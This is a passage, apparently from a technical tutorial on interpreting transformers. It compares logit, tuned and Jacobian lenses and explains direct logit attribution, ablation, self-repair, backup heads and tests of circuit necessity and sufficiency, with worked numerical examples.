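The plain lens is sometimes enough. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, to follow chains of relations from one entity to the next. In one model, the lens's top token at the position where the model gives its answer was always the correct intermediate entity, even on chains longer than any in training. At the relation positions, the lens was rarely right. A second model, trained with a different scheme, stored the intermediate entities at the relation positions instead. Whether the lens reveals an intermediate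 step can therefore depend on which position is read.

In most language models, the lens works less well in the early and middle layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) attributes this to the lens's assumption that every layer stores a concept along the direction that the unembedding matrix uses for it. Only the last layers have to match that matrix. Earlier layers can use whatever directions suit the computation that follows, and the layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix them.

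*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt with "Mars" as its intermediate step and "red" as its answer, the logit lens tracked both words in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. If "Mars" is missing from a middle layer, the model may not have worked it out yet, or may have stored it in a direction that W_U does not match.

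### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens reads everything that has accumulated in the stream. Because the stream is a sum, direct logit attribution can divide the final scores among the components that produced them. If o_i is what component i adds at the last position, its direct contribution to the logit difference between C and B is

contribution = (u_C − u_B) · o_i / s

Here u_C and u_B are the unembedding vectors for the two tokens, with the normalisation's learned weights multiplied in, and s is the scale by which the final normalisation divides the stream. If the model's normalisation also subtracts the mean, researchers first subtract the mean of o_i from o_i. The scale depends on all the components together, so they freeze it at its value from the full run. Otherwise the contributions would not add up to the logit difference.

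Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream has two coordinates, where the first gives the score of C and the second gives the score of B. The components' outputs add up to (7, 1). The scale is the root mean square of these coordinates, √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5.

| Component | Output | Contribution to C | Contribution to B | Contribution to C − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and earlier layers | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
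| Attention head | (5, −2) | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| MLP | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The head contributes more than the total difference between C and B, because the earlier layers favour B. It both raises C and lowers B, which the last column alone doesn't show. The MLP raises both tokens equally, so it adds nothing to the difference.

Deleting the head would lower the difference by 1.59, not 1.4, even if no other component's output changed. The remaining outputs add up to (2, 3), whose scale is about 2.55, so the difference would become −1 / 2.55 = −0.39. In a real model, later components' outputs also change, and the gap between direct and total effects can be much larger.

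The method also leaves out a head's effects through later components. In the indirect-object circuit, S-inhibition heads help by changing where the name movers attend, and little of that effect would appear in the S-inhibition heads' direct contributions. The same is true of any head that acts at an earlier token position, because its output can reach the answer only through later attention heads.

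Multiplying o_i by the whole unembedding matrix, instead of by two of its vectors, gives a ranked list of the tokens a component promotes. Apart from the frozen scale, this list accurately describes the component's direct effect on the logits. But later layers may use o_i in ways the list doesn't show.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, encountered this problem even in a model built to be readable, whose units respond to specific features of the text. Multiplying the middle-layer units' outputs by the unembedding matrix gave unintelligible results, but a learned translation for each layer made them readable. Even then, only about half of the units had outputs matching a recognisable category of words, while the rest mostly dealt with abstract concepts. The proportion may differ in ordinary models, but a component can clearly have a specific job without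 writing anything that looks like a word.

### Reading a head's weights

Both methods so far need a prompt. A third readout uses only the head's weights and the model's embedding and unembedding matrices:

M = W_E W_V W_O W_U

This formula treats vectors as rows, so it runs from left to right. W_E turns a token into its embedding, W_V W_O is the head's OV matrix, and W_U turns the result into token scores. The entry in row i and column j is how much the head would raise the score of token j if it attended only to token i. If the diagonal is positive, the head raises the score of whatever token it attends to, which is called copying, and if the diagonal is negative, it lowers that score, which is called suppression.

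Here is an invented copying head with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Attended token | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Suppose the head puts 70% of its attention on C, 20% on B and 10% on A at the final "are" of the syllogism prompt. Its effect on C is 0.7 × 3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.8, and its effect on B is 0.2 × 3 − 0.7 − 0.1 = −0.2. The head therefore raises C relative to B by 2.0.

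Reversing every sign in the table gives a suppression head. If this head puts 70% of its attention on B and 20% on C, it lowers B by 1.8 and raises C by 0.2, so it also favours C by 2.0. Direct logit attribution would give the two heads the same score for the difference between C and B, but their weights show that one copies the right answer and the other suppresses the wrong one. The syllogism circuit of Kim and colleagues contains a suppression head.

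GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so its version of this table has about 2.5 billion entries for each head. Researchers therefore check a sample of relevant tokens, as Wang and colleagues did with names, or summarise the matrix. Elhage and colleagues summarise it with its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors that stay on the same line. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives 1 if all are positive, which suggests copying, and −1 if all are negative. The toy copying head has eigenvalues 4, 4 and 1, so it scores 1.

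The weight readout leaves out much of what happens in a real run. It omits the normalisation before the head and before the output, so the size of its entries can't be compared with logits or between heads. It also uses raw embeddings as the head's input, but a head in layer 10 reads a stream that ten earlier layers have changed, and it may copy the processed form of a name without copying the raw one. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking each name's vector after the first MLP. The weights also have to be read alongside the attention pattern, because a head with a perfect copying matrix contributes nothing to the answer if it never attends to the right token.

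### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to fix the mismatch between layers with a learned translation. As Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, set it out, each layer gets its own matrix A_ℓ and constant vector b_ℓ, and the usual decoding step follows:

scores = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Researchers train the lens to predict the model's final token probabilities from the vector at layer ℓ. They keep the model fixed and choose A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones.

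The tuned lens is useful for finding out when a model settles on an answer. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options rose to the top of the lens's ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and that their order changed in the second half. To test this, they took the internal state from a question about sentiment and inserted it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late one. The change came at about the layer that the lens had indicated.

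The same training can hide intermediate steps. A lens gets a better training score if it gives the final answer as soon as it can infer it from early clues. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens of Gurnee and colleagues ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. "Mars" appeared in only some layers, and always lower in the ranking. A researcher who used this lens alone might conclude that the model went directly to the answer.

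Tuned-lens readouts from early layers have another weakness. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, and almost none came from the learned matrix. The tuned lens's better predictions at these depths therefore reflected which tokens are likely in general, not information from the prompt.

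This affects how to interpret Gupta and colleagues' results on Pythia-6.9B, an open model. At the first layer, one of the ten most common tokens was the top prediction in more than 75% of tuned-lens readouts, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. They conclude that the model begins with statistical guesses and refines them, but a lens with a constant preference for common words could produce much the same pattern. They also tested the lens and report that the results reflect information in the early layers, and the evidence about the constant comes from a different model, so the question remains open.

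### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, also uses a matrix for each layer, but derives it from the effects of small changes. A small change to the stream at layer ℓ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect to first order. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit change in one coordinate of the vector at layer ℓ.

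Because the model is nonlinear, this matrix differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 passages of general text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over passages, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

They then use the average in place of all the remaining layers:

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

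A two-coordinate example shows what the extra matrix, J_ℓ, does. Suppose the unembedding takes the score for "the" from the first coordinate and the score for "Mars" from the second, but a middle layer stores Mars as (3, 0). The logit lens would rank "the" first. If later layers normally move the first coordinate's value to the second, multiplying by J_ℓ turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the Jacobian lens ranks "Mars" first.

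The averaging also includes effects on later positions in many different contexts, so a high score means that the vector generally makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. "Mars" can therefore rank first even when the model is about to output "red".

For each passage, computing the matrices takes one run of the model and one backward pass (which computes gradients) per coordinate of the stream. Each readout then needs only a matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as ten passages gave better results than the other two lenses. *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has ready-made matrices for some open models. The matrices should come from the exact model under study. *Silent Dissent* recalculated them for Google's Gemma because the available ones came from the base model, before instruction training.

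Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined when an average Jacobian is a good substitute for the remaining layers. Let y be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions. The best linear prediction of y from h, by least squares, has the slope

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If h follows a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals W*. Real activations are not Gaussian, and even the best linear map can't reproduce a nonlinear function. On the open model Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the output, which helps explain why the lens gives mostly noise in early layers. Yan and colleagues got better readouts of intermediate concepts by averaging over only the 10% to 20% of positions where the Jacobian was largest.

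Some of the noise in early layers comes from how the gradients are computed. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) treats the normalisation scales and part of the MLPs' nonlinearity as constants in the backward pass, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", this version ranked "Japan" highly at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the ordinary Jacobian lens did so only at layer 14. The smallest models showed no improvement, but the advantage grew with model size.

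If "Japan" appears early, it could just be an association with the word "sushi" that the model never uses for its answer. The post tested this on 30 two-step questions by removing the lens's direction for the intermediate word. On nearly all the models, this reduced accuracy much more than removing the ordinary Jacobian lens's direction.

Another variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar activations and then combines the averages using weights. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, its developers chose the weights so that the lens would reveal the intermediate step in questions where they knew it. This improves the readouts, but a researcher who uses the lens to look for intermediate steps should use test questions that differ from those used to fit it.

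### How much the lenses differ

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six kinds of prompt. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept, a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's predicted output. They measured how often each lens placed this token among its top-ranked tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and on passages that suggest an unnamed concept, but substantial on arithmetic, rhyme planning, misspelled words and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last and almost never found the concept on two of the six.

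The readouts varied with depth as follows:

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Mostly independent of the input | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly noise | Likely final answer | Intermediate steps begin to appear |
| 62–92% | Intermediate steps appear | Likely final answer | Intermediate steps |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

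The lenses ranked differently when the test was to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The ranking therefore depends on whether the test measures how well a lens recovers intermediate steps or outputs.

This helps explain why *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test was whether each lens recovered the model's next token, which the Jacobian lens is known to do badly. The Jacobian lens also did worse at recovering tokens one to five positions further on. That result is harder to dismiss because the lens's matrix includes effects on later positions. But the post did not test intermediate steps, and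 the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

Model size alone may not be the reason. The evidence is a single example in *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, which applies both lenses to a model with 0.8 billion parameters given the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). In the middle of the model, "season" and "summer" ranked first or second with the Jacobian lens, but 999th or lower with the logit lens.

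In other studies the choice of lens mattered less. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for suppressed tokens, which a model represents internally but does not output, in the Italian model Minerva-7B. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. At other depths the gap was two or three prompts. According to the paper, these counts alone do not show which lens is right when the two disagree. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts, using only one random seed, and found no sign of a significant effect on its results.

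Petrowitsch and colleagues tested lenses on weights by training hidden behaviours into the open model Qwen3.5-4B. They translated the main directions of the resulting weight change into tokens and checked how highly a word naming the behaviour ranked. The J++-lens gave a better rank than the logit lens in all 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved on the logit lens's typical rank across layers in 10 settings, but seldom on its rank after combining all layers, because the Jacobian lens promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. When reading a head's weights, one could likewise pass its output through a Jacobian before the unembedding, which would address part of the mid-layer problem.

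### Choosing a readout for a reasoning task

The choice depends mainly on whether the intermediate step has a name and how many tokens the name takes.

| Intermediate step | Example | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | "Mars" | Jacobian lens, with the logit lens as a check |
| A name of several tokens | "photosynthesis" | First token, then a template lens |
| A property without an obvious name | A name has occurred before | Activation patching or a trained probe |

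For a single-token step, the researcher should fix the expected word and the position to read before looking at the results. The word should be in neither the prompt nor the answer, as in Gurnee and colleagues' test. This rules out the simplest syllogisms, because their middle term B is already in the prompt and may rank high only for that reason. If the word also ranks high under the logit lens, the result does not depend on a fitted matrix. If it ranks high only under the Jacobian lens, particularly in the middle layers, the result is still worth pursuing but needs more support from interventions. The tuned lens is better for locating the layer where the final answer emerges.

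The next step is to find the heads that wrote the intermediate word, "Mars". Direct logit attribution for "red" could miss them entirely, because they write "Mars" instead. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction associated with one token. The dot product of the "Mars" row with an earlier component's output measures how much that component added to the "Mars" direction at layer ℓ, up to the normalisation.

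Any ranking should come with a look at the tokens themselves. In the GPT-2 post, keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries made the lens appear to win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine tokens ranked first across 60 prompts, and all were common filler such as commas and spaces.

A name of several tokens has no row of its own in W_U, so all of these lenses can show only pieces of it. For "photosynthesis", Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens gave "phot" at best, and for "blackmail" it gave "black", which could easily mean the colour. *Silent Dissent* looks for the first token of each important word in a name and drops any token that two of the possible answers share. This takes little compute, but a first token can still belong to many unrelated words.

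Gurnee and colleagues' template lens avoids the problem by giving each whole word its own direction. They had Claude write short passages that each stop just before a given word w, for about 12,700 common words. They averaged the model's activations at the end of the passages for w to get μ_w, and calculated

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. A high product of t_w and an activation means that the activation resembles those that come just before w. This lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. But it can find only words on its list, and because it learns from moments when the model is about to say a word, it shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

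Some intermediate steps don't correspond to words. The indirect-object circuit depends on whether a name has occurred before, and there is no reason to expect the residual stream to encode that as a token. A readout can therefore miss information that a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width even though no number appeared in the Jacobian lens. For such steps, activation patching with prompts that differ only in the relevant property is a better guide, and a head should not be left out of a circuit just because its top tokens make no sense.

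## Testing necessity by removing the circuit

A readout can suggest what a circuit does, and removing the circuit tests whether the model depends on it. The result can understate the circuit's importance if later components compensate for its loss, or overstate it if the ablation disrupts the model so badly that it fails at everything.

### The whole circuit, then head by head

The researcher first ablates every component of the circuit in the same run and leaves the rest of the model intact. In the earlier invented example, this gave a removal score of 0.75.

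The second step is cumulative. The researcher ranks the heads, ablates the first, then the first two, and so on. For a circuit of four heads, the results might look like this:

| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All four | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Head 3 looks the most important, but it may only be the last one ablated of three heads that can do the same job. If so, the large loss would come with whichever of the three the researcher ablated last. The curve shows how many heads must be ablated before the model fails at the task, but not how much each head contributes.

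Single-head results can't predict the curve either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the loss from ablating a set equals the sum of the individual losses plus an interaction term for every pair and larger group in it. When two heads form an OR arrangement worth 4 logits, ablating either one alone loses nothing, so the interaction term is 4. Rankings by single-head effects also depend on how researchers measure those effects. In GPT-2 small, rankings from noising and denoising correlated at 0.92 on the indirect-object task when the contrast prompts swapped the two names, but at only 0.51 when the prompts used three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

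### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest necessity claim is that performance falls when the circuit is gone, which is also true of many random sets of heads.

A stronger claim is that removing the circuit lowers performance to the level of a model with everything ablated, a removal score of 1. Performance can fall further. In the same study of GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered it by about 4.7, giving a removal score of about 1.28. If the model started near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, it ended up giving the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A score above 1 suggests that the remaining heads were shifting the output towards the wrong answer, rather than providing no information about the answer.

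The strongest necessity claim is that nothing outside the circuit could do the task. Removing the circuit refutes this claim if the rest of the model still succeeds. A failure doesn't confirm the claim, because it shows only that the rest of the model did not do the task on these prompts with these replacement values. Components can have an ability that they don't use on the test prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the backup name movers of the indirect-object circuit sometimes copy names in more general text without any ablation. The backups also began copying names when they received the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read.

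### Self-repair

Ablating all three name movers reduced the model's performance so little that Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the ablated model. They found other heads writing the correct name to the output, and labelled the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the repeated name.

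This tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. The model's task was to complete factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer.

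Self-repair becomes visible when a researcher compares two measurements of the same component:

- The **total effect** is the change in the score when the researcher replaces the component's output and lets everything after it recompute. This is what an ordinary ablation measures.
- The **direct effect** is the change when the researcher replaces the output but holds every other component at its original value. Direct logit attribution gives nearly the same number, as long as the replacement value itself contributes little.

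Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between them:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose that a head contributes 1.5 to the logit difference directly, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.4. Self-repair is then −0.4 − (−1.5) = 1.1. Reading every component's direct contribution before and after the ablation shows where the 1.1 came from. Here is one possible breakdown, again with invented numbers:

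| Source | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Later attention heads | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Later MLPs | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| All other components | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Rescaling by the final normalisation | – | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Logit difference | 3.1 | 2.7 | −0.4 |

The later heads contribute more than before, as backup heads do. The later MLPs still suppress the answer, but less than before. The remaining 0.2 comes from the final normalisation, which now divides the residual stream by a smaller number.

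This comparison works best for heads that write the answer directly. An S-inhibition head has a small direct effect and a large total effect because it works through the name movers, so the formula gives it negative self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage when the head's direct effect is positive. Repair and breakage can also cancel out, so if a head's direct and total effects are equal, ablating it may have removed 1 logit through breakage and restored 1 through repair.

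Later components usually repair only part of the damage from an ablation. McGrath and colleagues found that after ablations in the middle layers of their model, later components made up for about 70% of the loss. Attention layers did most of the compensating after early ablations. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the score of the model's top token and now lowered it less.

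### Normalisation, backups and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair needs no other component to respond. Model components often push the stream in similar directions, so removing one tends to make the stream shorter, and the final normalisation then amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing but the normalisation after it, the change in the right answer's logit is

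change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

where S and S′ are the scales before and after ablation. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributes 0.5 of it, and a scale ratio of 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale has repaired more than a third of the loss. On a logit difference of 3, the same rescaling would restore only about 0.05, which is another reason to prefer that score.

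Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get this figure, and treat it as a rough indication. The rest of the repair comes from later heads and MLPs. In the MLPs, a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair through "anti-erasure". Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved differed between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

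Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their account, the compensating components are counterweights that already oppose the ablated one in the normal model. To test this, they changed the strength of a signal gradually. They found neurons that carry a model's verdict on whether a statement is true, and set them to values between their normal level (a dose of 1) and their level on a matching statement with the opposite verdict (a dose of −1). If λ is the dose, a later unit's contribution should follow a straight line:

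contribution = own + γλ

A counterweight has a negative slope γ. For example, with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, it contributes −0.3 in the normal model and 0.2 once the signal is removed. An ordinary ablation would show only the 0.5 rise, which looks like a backup switching on.

Across four models, 68 of the 81 later units tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The units were chosen because their outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth, so these proportions may not hold for other units. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads that the intervention could reach also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined. Rushing and Nanda found 30% using different tasks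 and measures, so the two figures do not directly conflict, but they suggest that the share varies widely.

The dispute affects how to interpret a small effect from removing a component. McGrath and colleagues give two toy models in which ablating an earlier component doesn't change the output. In the first model, a later component always cancels whatever the earlier one writes, so the earlier one never influences the output. In the second, the earlier component normally produces the answer, and a later one supplies it only when the earlier one fails. Likewise, the total effect of ablating a head is a fair measure of what the head achieves in the normal model if later components partly cancel its output, but it is too low if they act as a true backup.

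The best-known backups don't fit neatly into either case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remeasured the eight backup name movers and found that they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation. Removing the three name movers raised this contribution to 1.68, while the overall logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' contribution also grew steadily as more name movers were removed, which fits a proportional response at least as well as a switch.

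### Pinning the backups

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts first and keeps another from acting. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In this version of the rock-throwing example, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's passes through empty air. A simple removal test still fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. One remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

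Researchers can do the same in a model by pinning components, which means holding them at their normal values during an ablation. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and pinned the eight backups at the outputs they had produced before the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been helping to preserve the answer.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn pinning into a general method for cases where nobody knows which heads are the backups:

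1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run it again, giving the heads under test their values from a contrast prompt.
3. In that second run, pin a random selection of later heads at their stored values and let everything else recompute.
4. Record the loss, repeat with other selections, and average.

In the indirect-object circuit, this reversed the ranking of the two groups:

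| Group | Loss without pinning | Average loss with pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without pinning, the backups appear five times as important as the name movers they back up, but with pinning they appear about half as important.

Pinning every later component leaves only a head's direct effect, so it understates the importance of heads that work through others. For example, an S-inhibition head would look useless if the name movers could not respond to it. Pinning only some of the later heads is a compromise, and the best proportion seems to differ between models. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used pinning to search for circuits, pinning all eligible heads made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task, but removing them hurt performance on that task less.

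### When the damage is too broad

A large fall in performance can also be misleading, because ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real input would produce and that training did not prepare it for. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. They also suggest freezing the normalisation or using path patching, so that the ablation disturbs less of the model. If performance falls much less under a gentler replacement, the original replacement itself probably caused much of the damage.

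Even a gentle ablation can disrupt a component that every task needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the output of GPT-2's first MLP with its value from a contrast prompt removed the model's ability to do every task they tested. Judged by the removal score alone, that MLP would be a perfect one-component circuit for both indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement.

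The remedy is to ablate the same circuit while the model does other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine the results into a "net" score, using the removal score they call "kill":

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

The cap at 1 prevents a circuit from scoring higher because removing it does more damage than ablating everything. The floor at 0 stops an improvement on one task from hiding damage to another. Suppose that removing a circuit gives a kill score of 0.75 on its own task and 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05 on four others. The −0.05 counts as 0, so the average damage elsewhere is 0.60 / 4 = 0.15 and the net score is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. The first MLP would score about 0, because removing it destroys performance on every task.

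They compared several ways of ranking heads on five tasks in each of three models. The tasks were indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated sequences, and keeping track of which object is in which box. For each ranking, they ablated the top head, then the top two, and so on up to about 25, then averaged the scores with extra weight on small circuits. Their own method, JuntaLearner, scores whole sets of heads and gradually shrinks the sets.

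| Ranking method | Average kill | Average net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact ablation of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, a gradient estimate | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because the first benefits from settings chosen separately for each task and score. Accounting for interactions was only slightly better on average than one-at-a-time ablation, although its worst case was better. Using the net score changed the results more for the other methods. On Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the best methods' kill scores on four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It tended to pick the same heads for different tasks, and removing them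 damaged the other tasks more than the target.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, applied a similar check to step-by-step deduction. They looked for heads that select premises, match them to rule conditions and choose which rule to apply. Setting these heads, about 3% of the total, to zero reduced the share of correct reasoning steps to nearly zero in every model they tested. Ablating the same number of random heads did far less damage, even when they came from the same layers. After the circuit was ablated, the models could still write reasoning in the right format, so the errors were not simply the result of incoherent output.

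As a control, Nguyen and colleagues tested the ablated model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores fell less than on deduction, but not negligibly, and they conclude that the heads are important for deduction but not exclusive to it. They also acknowledge that zero ablation may have caused some of the damage. MMLU is not the best possible control, because it depends largely on knowledge learned in training, while many of the ablated heads retrieve facts and rules from the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the ablated model could no longer retrieve the information in the problem. A task that requires looking up facts in a long prompt, but no deduction, would show whether the heads are specific to reasoning or to retrieval.

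The control tasks should therefore be as similar as possible to the target task, except for the step that the circuit supposedly performs. For the syllogism prompt, one control could be repeating a letter from an equally long prompt.

### Whether to include the backups

A circuit should include backup heads if it is supposed to predict how the model responds to damage. Wang and colleagues require a complete circuit to behave like the full model even after the same heads are removed from both. They compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. But when they removed the same heads from the simpler circuit and the model, the circuit's performance often collapsed while the model kept working.

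Gong and colleagues found a similar gap. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the model, and compared how much the logit difference dropped in each. The drops differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backup heads. Adding the eight heads selected by their method reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. The method ranks each head by how much more its ablation changes the output once the name movers are gone, so researchers don't need to know in advance which heads are backups. In eight other models, the heads it selected were also better additions to induction-head circuits than randomly selected heads.

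Anyone who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to know the backups, since removing only the primary heads may achieve very little.

The argument for leaving out components that help only after an ablation is that a circuit should explain what the model does when nobody interferes with it. Similarly, a description of how the bottle broke can omit Billy, because he did not break it. Including every component that might help after some ablation would also make circuits larger, and the list would depend on which components the researcher chose to remove first. Chen and colleagues show that the minimal circuit that reproduces the model's output differs from the minimal circuit whose removal destroys it. The first needs only one branch of each OR gate but all branches of each AND gate, while the second needs all branches of each OR gate but only one of each AND gate.

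The case for including backups in an explanation of normal behaviour is weakest when they contribute nothing in the normal model. The backup name movers do contribute, since their 0.57 was more than a fifth of the original logit difference in Gong and colleagues' test. Counterweights are also active in the normal model, so even an account limited to normal behaviour should mention them. A practical solution is to list primary heads, backups and counterweights separately, and to report the removal score for the primary heads both alone and with the backups. If the first score is low and the second high, the circuit has spare capacity, and the claim of necessity applies only to the primary heads and backups together.

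## Testing sufficiency by running the circuit alone

Removing a circuit can show that a model depends on it, but not that the circuit contains everything the task needs, as the earlier AND arrangement illustrates. To test sufficiency, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit so that only the circuit runs. In the invented example, this gave a faithfulness score of 0.86.

To see where the performance comes from, the researcher can start with everything ablated and add the circuit's heads back one at a time:

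| Heads running | Logit difference | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| All four | 2.6 | 0.2 |

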